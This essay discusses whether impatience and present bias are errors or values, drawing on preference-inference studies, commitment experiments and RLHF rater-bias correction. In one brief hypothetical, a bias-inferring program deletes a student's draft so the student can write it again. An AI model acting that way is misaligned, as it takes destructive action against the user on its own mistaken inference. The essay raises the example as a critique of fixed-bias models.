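### When the plan is the mistake

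Evidence that people make mistakes doesn't always favor their earlier choice. *Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (2021) is about people who overestimate how much their future feelings will resemble their present ones. They may plan more work than they will want to do once they are tired. In that case, the mistake may be the plan rather than the failure to carry it out.

Suppose each task earns 10 at a later date, δ is 1, and doing x tasks gives a rested person disutility of x²/2. The best plan is to do 10 tasks. Two people each plan to do 10 but do only 8. The first is unexpectedly tired on the day, which raises their disutility by a quarter. The second is as rested as they expected to be but has β = 0.8. An observer who assumes both are present-biased and uses the long-run criterion would hold both to their plans. This would raise the second person's payoff from 48 to 50 but lower the first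 person's from 40 to 37.5. The same error can affect comparisons between groups, because a more tired population may look more impatient.

Present focus may also depend on risk. In an experiment reported in *Temptation* (Reddinger, 2024), workers divided about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days before the workday and again when the work was about to begin. Present bias was stronger when the consequence of a choice was certain as well as immediate. An observer who measured β in choices with immediate, certain consequences and applied it to uncertain ones would therefore correct for too much bias. The result doesn't show whether the special appeal of immediate, certain outcomes is an error or a taste.

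Giving in to temptation can even be the right decision, if resisting the 10 takes more effort than the wait is worth. A helper could then make the person better off by putting the 10 out of reach, but would harm them by urging them to resist it.

*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* classifies temptation as a failure of self-control and doubt about the future as a reasonable response to limited knowledge. It adds that people who struggle with temptation tend to notice they are acting against their own goals. By that standard, an observer has little reason to suspect a mistake when someone always takes the 10 and never regrets it.

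### Which impatience do people object to?

If people agreed about which kinds of impatience are mistakes, a designer could use their judgment without settling the philosophical question. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) studied how 303 people in Cologne restricted the choices of others. Participants decided which options another person could choose. In one round, the options were €15 in six months, €3 today with €10 in six months, and €5 today with €1 in six months. Participants could also send advice, so they didn't have to withhold an option to express disapproval.

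Participants withheld the least patient option 32.7 percent of the time, the middle one 11.6 percent and the most patient one 5.1 percent. When they imposed a restriction, 65 percent said it made the other person better off. The 38.3 percent of participants who never withheld anything advised against impatience much as everyone else did. People thus seem to agree more about which choices are unwise than about whether to prevent them.

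Participants did not object to present bias in particular. In some rounds, the researchers delayed every payment by a week, so that no option offered immediate money. Participants then chose more patiently for themselves and expected others to do the same. If they had wanted only to protect people from present bias, they should have relaxed their restrictions. Instead, they restricted slightly more, though the difference could be due to chance. A program that adopted their premise would correct a low δ as well as a low β, whereas the long-run criterion leaves δ alone.

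Some of the disapproval may have been of bad deals rather than impatience. Someone who takes €5 today and €1 later gives up €14 in six months to get €5 now. Anyone who can borrow at ordinary rates would do better to take the €15, however impatient they are.

Participants also demanded more patience from people who called themselves impatient and often regretted their decisions than from people who were impatient and happy about it. This suggests that regret is one of the signs people use to recognize a mistake, as embarrassment was at the spelling bee.

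There is much less evidence about whether people in different cultures would agree. The Cologne experiment used a single laboratory. Joan Miller compared how Americans and Indians explain everyday behavior, not how impatient they are. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research showing that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions and that people tend to overlook their own biases.

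Even within the Cologne group, participants who were more patient themselves required more patience from others. They also tended to believe, wrongly, that other people's choices would resemble their own. The researchers found a similar pattern in opinions about real policies, where lighter drinkers were more in favor of raising alcohol taxes in a neighboring country. A patient designer listing shared biases would probably include more kinds of impatience than an impatient designer would, and each might expect most users to agree with their own list.

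## Can an algorithm learn the biases instead?

A designer who doesn't trust any list of biases could give a program a flexible model of planning and let it learn from behavior how people go wrong. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea on simulated people in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. To show how a fixed list can mislead, they describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting to finish in two weeks, and misses the deadline because that forecast was wrong. A program that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

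### Twelve simulated people

Each task took place in a random maze of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Any move could fail and send the person sideways. Shah and colleagues simulated a rational person and five biased ones. Two of the biased people, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, behave like Alice and Beth on their walks to lunch. A myopic person sees only nearby rewards, an overconfident one underestimates the risk of slipping, and an underconfident one overestimates it. Shah and colleagues also simulated a noisy version of each of the six, for twelve in total.

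The program's planner is a neural network that takes a maze and its rewards and returns a policy. Its design imitates the standard method for calculating the best plan, but training can change the details. To reproduce the observed behavior, the program can adjust the planner while holding the rewards fixed, or adjust the rewards while holding the planner fixed.

Shah and colleagues tried two ways of combining these steps. In the known-rewards version, the program learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the near-rational version, the program was given no rewards. It first trained the planner to imitate 7,000 simulated rational policies, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies of the person being studied.

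For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate a rational or a noisily rational person, then kept it fixed while inferring rewards. They also tried an exact planner that assumes rationality and uses no network. The table shows the percentage of the maximum true reward that someone would collect by planning optimally for the inferred rewards.

| Simulated person | Network, assumed rational | Network, assumed noisily rational | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, near-rational start | Exact planner, assumed rational |
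|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Noisy naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Noisy sophisticated | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |

On average, learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions. The largest gains for time-inconsistent people came when they were noisy and the program knew some rewards. Without known rewards, the program did about as well on these people as if it had assumed noisy rationality.

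Shah and colleagues nevertheless call their findings mixed, because they think the network's inaccuracy lowers scores more than learning the biases raises them. For a rational person, the exact planner scored 98.1 percent, while the learned planners scored 86.9 and 88.5. The exact planner also scored highest for all five biased people without noise, although its assumption about them was wrong. With noisy people it usually did much worse, and its average was below that of both learned planners. The results include no exact planner that allows for noise, so they don't show whether learning would still help without the network's inaccuracy.

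The scores also reveal little about patience. Shah and colleagues note that a program can do nearly as well as possible in these mazes by finding the best square, going there and staying. It can do this without estimating how much better that square is than a closer one, or how much the person minds waiting.

### Good predictions from useless rewards

Shah and colleagues also trained the planner and rewards together from scratch to see how much the near-rational start mattered. The inferred rewards were nearly useless, scoring 2.6 percent, yet this version predicted behavior better than any other for each of the twelve people. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 71 percent of the naive person's moves, compared with 62 percent for the version with the near-rational start. The exact planner predicted only 25 percent, partly because several moves are often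 equally good, but its inferred rewards scored 96.1 percent.

The score of 2.6 is the same for all twelve people, which suggests that training barely changed the rewards from their starting values. The network seems to have learned to predict moves largely without them, much like the planner in Theorem 1 that ignores its input. A researcher who chose whichever of these programs best predicted people's moves would therefore choose the one that had learned least about what people want.

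### Which premises get around the theorem?

Both versions assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and that this way of planning is fairly simple. These assumptions aren't enough, because they don't rule out the reversed planner, which treats every reward as its opposite.

The known-rewards version also assumes that the researcher knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. Someone who keeps walking to squares the researcher knows are good for them is not trying to avoid rewards, and if their route changes when the rewards change, they are not ignoring the rewards either.

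The near-rational version instead assumes that the person is close to optimal. This assumption affects only where training starts. Training changes the network in small steps and tends to end at an explanation near the starting one, so nobody has to specify how close to optimal people are.

Someone has to specify a rational person's discount function. If the simulated rational people have δ = 0.95, the program starts by treating a person who acts as if δ were 0.6 as mistaken, but it would start by treating the same person as rational if the simulated rational people had δ = 0.6.

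Even hyperbolic discounting may be rational in some circumstances. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes a common theory in which a reward faces a constant risk of disappearing, but the person doesn't know how large the risk is. Suppose the person's beliefs about the risk per unit of time, λ, follow an exponential distribution with mean k. The chance that the reward is still there after time t is then the average of exp(−λt), which equals 1/(1 + kt), the hyperbolic discount function. A program that starts from a model of a rational planner facing this uncertainty would therefore not treat hyperbolic discounting as a bias.

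### Could anyone supply the known rewards?

Sometimes an observer does know what a person is trying to achieve. Rawat and Rust give the example of chess, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A program could learn from enough games which kinds of mistakes players make. But a win is worth the same after 60 moves as after 20, so the games would not show how players weigh a delay.

For choices over time, the researcher needs to know how good each outcome is for the person at each date. In the 10-or-15 example, one person acts as if δ were 0.6 at every distance. Suppose two researchers label that person's choices to train a planner. One records the later reward as 15, because that is how good it will be when it arrives. The other records it as 9, on the view that this is what it is worth to the person now.

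A planner trained on the label of 15 learns to multiply next-period rewards by 0.6, while one trained on the label of 9 learns that the person compares values accurately. The person then chooses a reward of 14 now over a reward of 20 next period, which they treat as worth 12. A helper using the first planner concludes that the person overlooked the better option and gives them the 20, while a helper using the second gives them the 14. Both planners predict every choice correctly, and the helpers disagree only because the researchers labeled the same reward differently.

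Other sources of labels have similar problems. Sums of money are easy to record, but choices between them need not reflect patience. A game can award points at known moments, but players who care only about their final score won't care when the points arrive.

The researcher would also have to assume that what people do in the labeled tasks carries over to the choices being studied. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way in every task, but they call this a strong assumption because people probably use different rules of thumb in different kinds of task. A model of planning learned from short games may therefore not describe how someone decides about a pension.

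### Biases of attention

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the observer already knows the rewards and so doesn't need to infer them. The paper studies drivers who can't attend to everything. In its model, a driver first picks which objects to keep in mind and then plans as if nothing else were there. Each object takes some effort to track, so drivers mostly keep those that improve the plan, but they may also be biased toward or against noticing a certain kind of object.

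Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases in a simple driving game and tried to recover each driver's biases from 125 drives. Drivers gained 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 10 for hitting a traffic cone and lost 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice carried no penalty itself, but a car on it slipped 40 percent of the time. They recovered biases about cones and ice well, but biases about parked cars less well, because the penalty for hitting one was so large that drivers usually attended to parked cars whatever their bias. In a more realistic simulator, they recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from 80 drives each, about 12 minutes of driving.

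They also tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain a driver who tends to overlook ice. They let the program fit the noise in the driver's choices, a bonus for driving over ice between cones, and the discount factor. The fit was still poor. The real driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted driver mostly crossed the first and sometimes never reached the goal.

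An observer can therefore sometimes notice that the assumed planner is wrong. But this worked because the program could change the rewards in only a few ways. Cao and colleagues proved that for any noisy policy and any δ, some reward function fits that policy. With complete freedom over the rewards, the program could therefore have matched the driver's moves without modeling attention.

Knowing the rewards matters because a driver who overlooks ice can behave just like one who doesn't mind skidding into a cone. An observer can tell them apart by knowing how bad a collision is for the driver. Likewise, someone who never thinks about retirement can behave just like someone who has thought about it and doesn't care. To tell those two apart this way, the observer would already have to know how much the second half of life matters to each of them. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards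 and biases together, and testing on real people, to future work.

### Deciding case by case whom to believe

Companies train language models partly on human judgments. Raters compare two answers, a program infers a reward function from their choices, and the model learns to produce answers with a high reward. Developers usually assume that raters are noisily rational, with the same σ for every comparison. Horter, Markham and colleagues let σ vary in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). They ask another language model how likely it is that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. They make σ larger when this probability, D, is higher, so the program learns less from the choice.

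In their main experiment, the formula was

1/σ = 1/(1 + exp(−30(0.4 − D))).

If the judge puts the probability of bias at 30 percent, 1/σ is 0.95, and the rater's choice gets nearly full weight. At 50 percent, 1/σ is 0.05. The program then assigns a 51 percent probability to the rater picking an answer that is better by 1, so it learns almost nothing from the choice.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias, using simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained on these ratings with a fixed σ gave the unbiased answer less than 2 percent of the time. Training with σ adjusted case by case raised the rate to 67.6 percent, from 42.4 percent before training. The adjustment helped even when five out of six ratings were biased.

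The success depended on how well the judge recognized each kind of bias. Adjustment raised accuracy by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds that the judge recognized more than 85 percent of the time, but by at most one point for four kinds where the judge did little better than guess. The judge also got some kinds of bias backwards. Horter and colleagues corrected this by testing the judge on 20 examples of each kind with known answers and reversing its verdicts where necessary. Someone therefore had to say which answers were mistakes before the researchers could tell which verdicts to reverse.

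For many questions used to study biases, logic or statistics can show which answers are wrong. In one famous example, most people think that a woman called Linda is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. No such rule shows that it is wrong to take 10 now over 15 later. If the judge calls that choice biased, the program ignores it, so for someone who makes the same choice every time, the program would ignore all the evidence that they are impatient.

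Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They say they allow it only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. Experiments have also shown present bias, but they have not settled whether it is irrational.

### Mistakes that fade

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* deals with errors that disappear on their own as people find out what they like. It assumes that the total error in their estimates over T choices grows more slowly than T. If the total is at most √T, for instance, the average error is at most 0.1 after 100 choices and 0.01 after 10,000.

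If the person is noisily rational, the observer can infer the rewards from how often they have chosen each option so far. Early mistakes stay in the record but make up a shrinking share of it. When the person's total error is at most √T, the observer's total error grows roughly like √(T log T), so its average error also shrinks to zero. The guarantee is weaker for options the person rarely chooses.

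Without assuming noisy rationality, the observer can guess that the person's last choice is best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these guesses is at most one more than the bound on the person's own total loss.

Present bias doesn't fit this description. Suppose that the person with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.95 is making an error, so that 15 next period is really worth 14.25 to them but they act as if it were worth 8.55. The error is 5.7 on every choice, so its average is still 5.7 after 10,000 choices. If σ = 1, this person takes the 10 about 81 percent of the time. An observer using the counting method would become more and more certain that the 10 is worth 1.45 more to them than the 15, when by assumption it is worth 4.25 less.

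Experience corrects ignorance, as when someone learns whether they like a film by watching it. But a person can receive two rewards many times, know exactly how good each one is, and still give extra weight to whichever is immediate. That extra weight may be part of what they value, in which case they have nothing to learn. Even if it is an error, receiving the rewards doesn't necessarily correct it.

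Practice may remove other causes of impatient behavior. A naive person may come to expect their own changes of mind, which can change what they do while β stays at 0.6. Someone who doubts promises may learn that people usually keep them, and the patient person who forecasts badly may learn to imagine later rewards more clearly. If someone becomes more patient with experience, an observer has some reason to think that they were mistaken before. But the observer can't conclude that impatience is a value just because it persists, since people never correct some of their errors.

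### Fitting rewards and foresight to real people

Apart from the economic models with exclusion restrictions, no recent study seems to estimate unknown rewards and an unknown discount function together from human behavior. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) come close in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. They analyzed 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. Their program infers each person's reward function and how far ahead the person plans in each situation. On the highway, the possible planning depths ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds.

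Allowing for limited foresight improved the predictions. In episodes it had not been trained on, the program predicted 64.7 percent of the pedestrians' moves and 71.8 percent of the drivers', compared with 54.9 and 62.9 percent for a standard method. But a program that copied people's behavior without inferring any rewards did better still, at 68.9 and 79.4 percent.

Kim and colleagues fix δ at 0.99 for everyone. During training, they also add some of the task's own rewards, such as a penalty for a collision, so the program doesn't have to infer everything that matters to people. They do not treat the inferred rewards as the true ones. Even the planning depth is hard to interpret. Each simulated planner counts rewards up to its depth and uses a learned estimate for later rewards. If those estimates were perfect, planners of every depth would learn the same way, so the inferred depth partly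 reflects the errors in the estimates.

The inferred depth is somewhat related to personality. On the highway, people who described themselves as more impulsive changed their depth more when a car was ahead, with a correlation of 0.42 after controlling for their scores. But this measure of change was only weakly reproducible across training runs. Both groups also took tests of how they discount delayed rewards, but the two hypotheses Kim and colleagues tested were about anxiety and impulsivity.

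*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does estimate δ together with preferences, but for language models. The models played games in which they could contribute to a common good or use up a shared resource. Abels and colleagues jointly estimated δ, the noise in each model's choices, how often it planned only one step ahead, and how much weight it gave to its own earnings, its partner's earnings, inequality and the environment. They warn that these factors can substitute for one another in explaining a choice. A low contribution may come from indifference to others, heavy discounting or a failure to plan, and in their model planning only one step ahead is the same as δ = 0.

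The researchers had much better conditions than an observer of people could expect. They knew the payoffs and the partner's strategy, and only a few weights described each model's preferences. Games lasted one to five rounds. In a final round there is no future to discount, so choices there can help separate the weights from δ, as in the two-period investment case. The researchers had also written instructions telling each model what to care about, so they could compare their estimates with those instructions.

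Even so, they had to decide how to classify δ. They class it as a behavioral parameter, along with the tendencies to repeat earlier actions and to choose at random, rather than as one of the model's preferences. But their introduction credits earlier experiments with measuring language models' "preferences over risk, time, and social outcomes".

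## What do interventions, commitments, self-reports and inner workings add?

The no-free-lunch theorem applies to an observer who sees only a person's behavior. Real observers can also change the person's circumstances, offer ways to restrict later choices, ask questions, or look at how the person reaches a decision.

### Exposing a bias by interfering

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly picks one of several options. Each option succeeds at a fixed rate that the user doesn't know. After every pick, the user sees whether it succeeded and updates their beliefs. For the next pick, they draw one plausible success rate for each option from those beliefs and choose the option with the highest draw. The observer sees the picks but not the outcomes.

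Suppose the user has a fixed perceptual bias. They recognize a success with probability u and mistake a failure for a success with probability v. An option with a true success rate of μ then appears to succeed at the rate

uμ + v(1 − μ).

Biechy and colleagues prove that the biased user makes any given sequence of picks with the same probability as an unbiased user who starts with the same beliefs and whose options really succeed at these apparent rates. Successes appear to both users at the same rates, so they form the same beliefs. If u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, for example, an option that succeeds 20 percent of the time seems to succeed 70 percent of the time, and one that succeeds 60 percent of the time seems to succeed only 50 percent. The biased user comes to favor the worse option, and the observer can't distinguish them from someone who has found the better one.

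In the version of confirmation bias that Biechy and colleagues study, the more a user expects from an option, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes. Such a user can get stuck on a poor option forever. In one set of 4,000 simulations, 1,824 users got stuck on an option that succeeded half the time, although another succeeded 80 percent of the time.

An observer can expose confirmation bias by making the user's favored option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. In simulations, the observer could tell the two apart with 95 percent accuracy after about 27 rounds when the user chose freely. When the observer could also force the user to keep picking the option, it took about 16 failures in a row. Nobody has proved whether an observer could detect this bias without interfering.

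The test assumes that the observer knows how confident the user was at the start. An unbiased user who had already seen the option succeed a thousand times would also reasonably keep choosing it after 16 failures. Biechy and colleagues tested simulated users and a language model, not people. They admit that real users would not put up with so many failures and say that designers should never fabricate outcomes. An intervention can also change the thing it is meant to measure. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products.

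### Which kind of bias does present bias resemble?

Forcing failures does not always reveal a fixed bias. If v = 0, the user sometimes misses a success but never imagines one, so the apparent success rate is u times the true rate. When the observer forces a failure, the biased and unbiased users both see a failure and keep behaving alike.

Present bias looks more like this fixed kind. A β of 0.6 multiplies every later reward by 0.6, whatever the person expects, just as u multiplies every success rate. Canceling the later reward reveals nothing about β, because any β times zero is zero. But an observer who knows the rewards can find β with other interventions, for example by raising the later reward until the person waits.

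However, the size of the factor doesn't show whether it is a mistake. In the perceptual case, an outcome either was a success or wasn't, so a user who misses successes is wrong about a fact. No similar fact shows that a later reward should count for more than 0.6 of its value. Interventions let an observer see more of the policy, but the no-free-lunch theorem applies even to an observer who sees all of it.

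Naivety is closer to confirmation bias, because it is a belief that evidence should correct. If someone predicts every month that they will exercise more than they do, an observer can show them their record and see whether the prediction changes.

### Paying to bind a later self

Five periods ahead, the person with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.95 values the 10 at 4.64 and the later 15 at 6.62. If they are sophisticated, they know they will take the 10 when the time comes, so they would pay up to about 2 units now to remove that option. Someone who chooses the 10 however far away the rewards are has no reason to pay for this, whether they are impatient or forecast badly.

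Economists often treat demand for commitment as strong evidence that people know about their present bias. But this demand doesn't show that they regard the bias as a mistake, even though they are paying to prevent the choice it would lead to. The person would pay the same 2 units whether they regarded β as a mistake or as part of what they value, because they foresee taking the 10 in either case.

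An observer who uses the commitment to judge the later choice has to assume that the self who signs has more authority than the self who has to comply. The long-run criterion makes this assumption, and it gives the wrong answer when the plan itself is the mistake, as it was for the person who was unexpectedly tired.

Even the weaker conclusion, that people who commit know about their present bias, needs support. Some students set themselves early deadlines, and economists have taken this as a sign that they know about their bias. But in Heidhues and Strack's model, where the payoffs from doing a task come from the same distribution every day, a person with quasi-hyperbolic preferences never wants an earlier deadline. Given an extra day to do a chore, they could skip today and face the shorter deadline from tomorrow, with costs drawn from the same distribution a day later. Students who choose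 early deadlines must therefore expect their circumstances to change, or have preferences of some other kind.

### Commitments to exercise less

In *Who chooses commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2021) offered commitment contracts to members of a gym in the American Midwest. In one question, people chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so its only advantage is that it gives people a reason to go. Even so, 49 percent took it, and 64 percent did when the target was eight visits.

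Carrera and colleagues also offered people a contract that paid $80 only if they visited the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted, depending on the threshold. Nearly half of those who committed to reaching a threshold also committed to staying below it, and no plan for self-control explains wanting both contracts.

Simple confusion doesn't seem to explain it either, because people who expected to make more visits thought they were more likely to meet the terms of the first kind of contract and less likely to meet those of the second. Carrera and colleagues think many people misjudged what the contracts were worth to them or felt some pressure to accept an offer. When few people should accept, random mistakes raise the share who do. If 5 percent of people really want a contract and everyone has a 10 percent chance of choosing wrongly, 14 percent will take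 it.

Carrera and colleagues also measured awareness by asking how much people would pay for a reward of $1 per visit. On average, people expected to make 12.92 visits with this reward and offered $18.30 for it. Consistent people would pay no more than the $12.92 they expected to earn, so the extra $5.38 suggests that people wanted the reward partly because it would make them go more often. Some of the extra may reflect eagerness to accept any reward, so Carrera and colleagues prefer an estimate that leaves out the first dollar. By that estimate, people valued each additional visit they could get themselves to make at $1.78. Random errors matter less here because some people offer too much and others too little.

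They also showed some people a graph of their past visits, which had no effect on forecasts. They showed others the same graph, asked them to estimate their average from it, and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by one visit a week. This made forecasts more realistic and raised what people would pay for incentives. But fewer people committed to going more, apparently because they were less confident of reaching the target. A person who refuses a commitment may therefore understand their present bias better than one who accepts.

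Carrera and colleagues estimate that the present-bias parameter β was about 0.55 with or without the stronger information. The β that people expected to have fell from 0.86 to 0.78 with the stronger information, which thus corrected part of their naivety.

### When commitment harms, and when people refuse help

Someone who knows they are present-biased but underestimates how strong the bias is may choose a commitment too weak to work. In the gym study, 35 percent of the people who wanted the 12-visit contract and received it missed the target. Carrera and colleagues estimate that taking this contract cost people $18.69 on average by the long-run criterion, a standard they acknowledge is disputed. *When Commitment Fails* reports a field experiment with low-income savers in which 55 percent defaulted on a savings plan, although they had chosen the plan and the penalty themselves.

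Other people turn down commitments that would save them money. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4,500 borrowers in Mexico City. A borrower leaves valuables, typically gold, worth more than the loan. Anyone who doesn't repay loses the valuables and any payments already made. Under the usual contract, borrowers can pay whenever they like before the loan is due. The researchers assigned some borrowers to a contract with three monthly payments and a small late fee, and let others choose between the two contracts.

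Monthly payments lowered borrowers' costs by 19 percent on average and made default 7.7 percentage points less likely, but only 11 percent of borrowers given a choice picked them. Borrowers who would have refused monthly payments also saved money when required to make them, and DiTraglia and colleagues found no sign that they saved less than those who would have accepted.

An observer who took these refusals at face value would infer that 89 percent of borrowers valued flexibility more than the expected savings. Impatience is a poor explanation, since only discount rates above 1,000 percent would justify the choice. Measured present bias didn't predict who chose monthly payments, though DiTraglia and colleagues note that their measure has limitations. They suspect overconfidence. On average, borrowers put their chance of recovering their valuables at 92 percent, but 44 percent of loans under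 the usual contract ended in default. Measured overconfidence didn't predict the choice either, so the cause remains uncertain.

The forecasts are still useful because an observer can check them against what happened. Calling them mistaken requires only the modest assumption that borrowers said what they believed. Concluding that a borrower should have monthly payments also requires assuming that the savings matter more to them than any flexibility they lose. DiTraglia and colleagues support this second assumption by showing that travel costs, the personal value of the valuables and the need for ready cash don't outweigh the savings.

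### Asking people what they want

The gym members also reported their goals and forecasts. Without incentives, they predicted an average of 11.5 visits over four weeks and made 7.2. The more people's goals exceeded their forecasts, the more they were willing to pay for incentives, which is some evidence that they meant the goals they reported.

People's forecasts could also express what they hope to do rather than what they expect to do. Carrera and colleagues didn't pay people for accurate forecasts, because a sophisticated person could use such a payment as a commitment, predicting many visits to give themselves a reason to make them. Their main evidence that the forecasts were sincere comes from the information experiment. If people had just been stating hopes, correcting their forecasts shouldn't have changed what they would pay for incentives in the way the model of present bias predicts.

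But a goal describes what someone wants at the time they state it. When people set a goal for the next four weeks, most of the effort is still well in the future, so their answer favors exercise for the same reason that their plans do. Once it is time to exercise, they might give a different but equally sincere answer. An observer who treats the goal as their real preference has to assume that people judge their own interests best in advance.

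Regret has a similar problem. Suppose someone takes 10 now over 15 next period. A period later, they have already enjoyed the 10, and the 15 would be arriving. If past pleasures no longer count for them, they will wish they had waited, even if they are a sound planner with δ = 0.6 who would make the same choice again. Regret may therefore show only that the benefits of a choice are over and its drawbacks have arrived.

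Regret is better evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest at that moment. A smoker who says "I wish I didn't want this" while lighting a cigarette is criticizing a choice that benefits them right now. The smoker may still be saying what they think others want to hear. Even if they are sincere, an observer can call the cigarette a mistake only by assuming that a person's considered opinion of a desire counts for more than the desire itself.

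### Looking inside the decision

Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show what an observer might learn from a person's thoughts. Alice holds two kings, which together with the shared cards give her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he is betting very confidently. Alice calls, so the players compare cards and the winner takes the money.

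She may be trying to win money. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand, the two goals are exact opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann write out a short program for each:

- The first estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half.
- The second estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half.

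Both programs call, but someone who could read the code would probably say that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob. Watching her play other hands, such as one where she knows Bob's cards, might also help, but interpreting them would again require normative assumptions.

An observer who reads the code also has to assume that its labels mean what they appear to mean, for example that "P_win" is Alice's estimate of her chance of winning. Philosophers call the question of how symbols get their meaning the *symbol grounding problem*. The problem is harder for a brain, which has no labels.

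The same approach could help distinguish the two people who always take 10 now over 15 next period. Both value the later reward at 9, but the impatient one expects the full 15 and the patient one expects only 9.47. An observer who could find the forecast in each person's brain would see these different numbers. To test whether a signal was a forecast, the observer could check whether it changed when the person got better information about the reward. This test relies on a premise about how forecasts work, which is easier to check than one about how much the person cares about the future.

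### Is this only more behavior?

Speech is behavior, so the theorem already covers it. Brain activity is not part of the policy, because two people can act alike in every situation and reach their decisions differently. But a skeptic can extend the theorem to cover brain activity too. For any record of someone's thoughts, words and actions, and any values, there is some account of how those values could have produced that record.

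The problem with this reply is that it applies to everything people say. If someone says there is milk in the fridge, their words fit the belief that there is milk, but they also fit the opposite belief if the person always says the reverse of what they think. We still treat speech as evidence about beliefs because we assume that people mostly mean what their words ordinarily mean, and we have tested this assumption many times in matters unrelated to patience. An observer who makes the same assumption about "I thought I would pay the loan back" adds very little that a reasonable person would doubt.

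The assumption works best for questions of fact, such as what someone believed or foresaw. In the 10-or-15 example, it could show that one person forecasts badly and the other doesn't, which is what a helper needs to know. It is less useful for the person with β = 0.6. They might report accurately that they give the present extra weight, and a brain scan might confirm it. They might also sincerely say that they wish they didn't. The helper would still have to decide whether to follow that wish or the choice the person makes when the 10 is available immediately.
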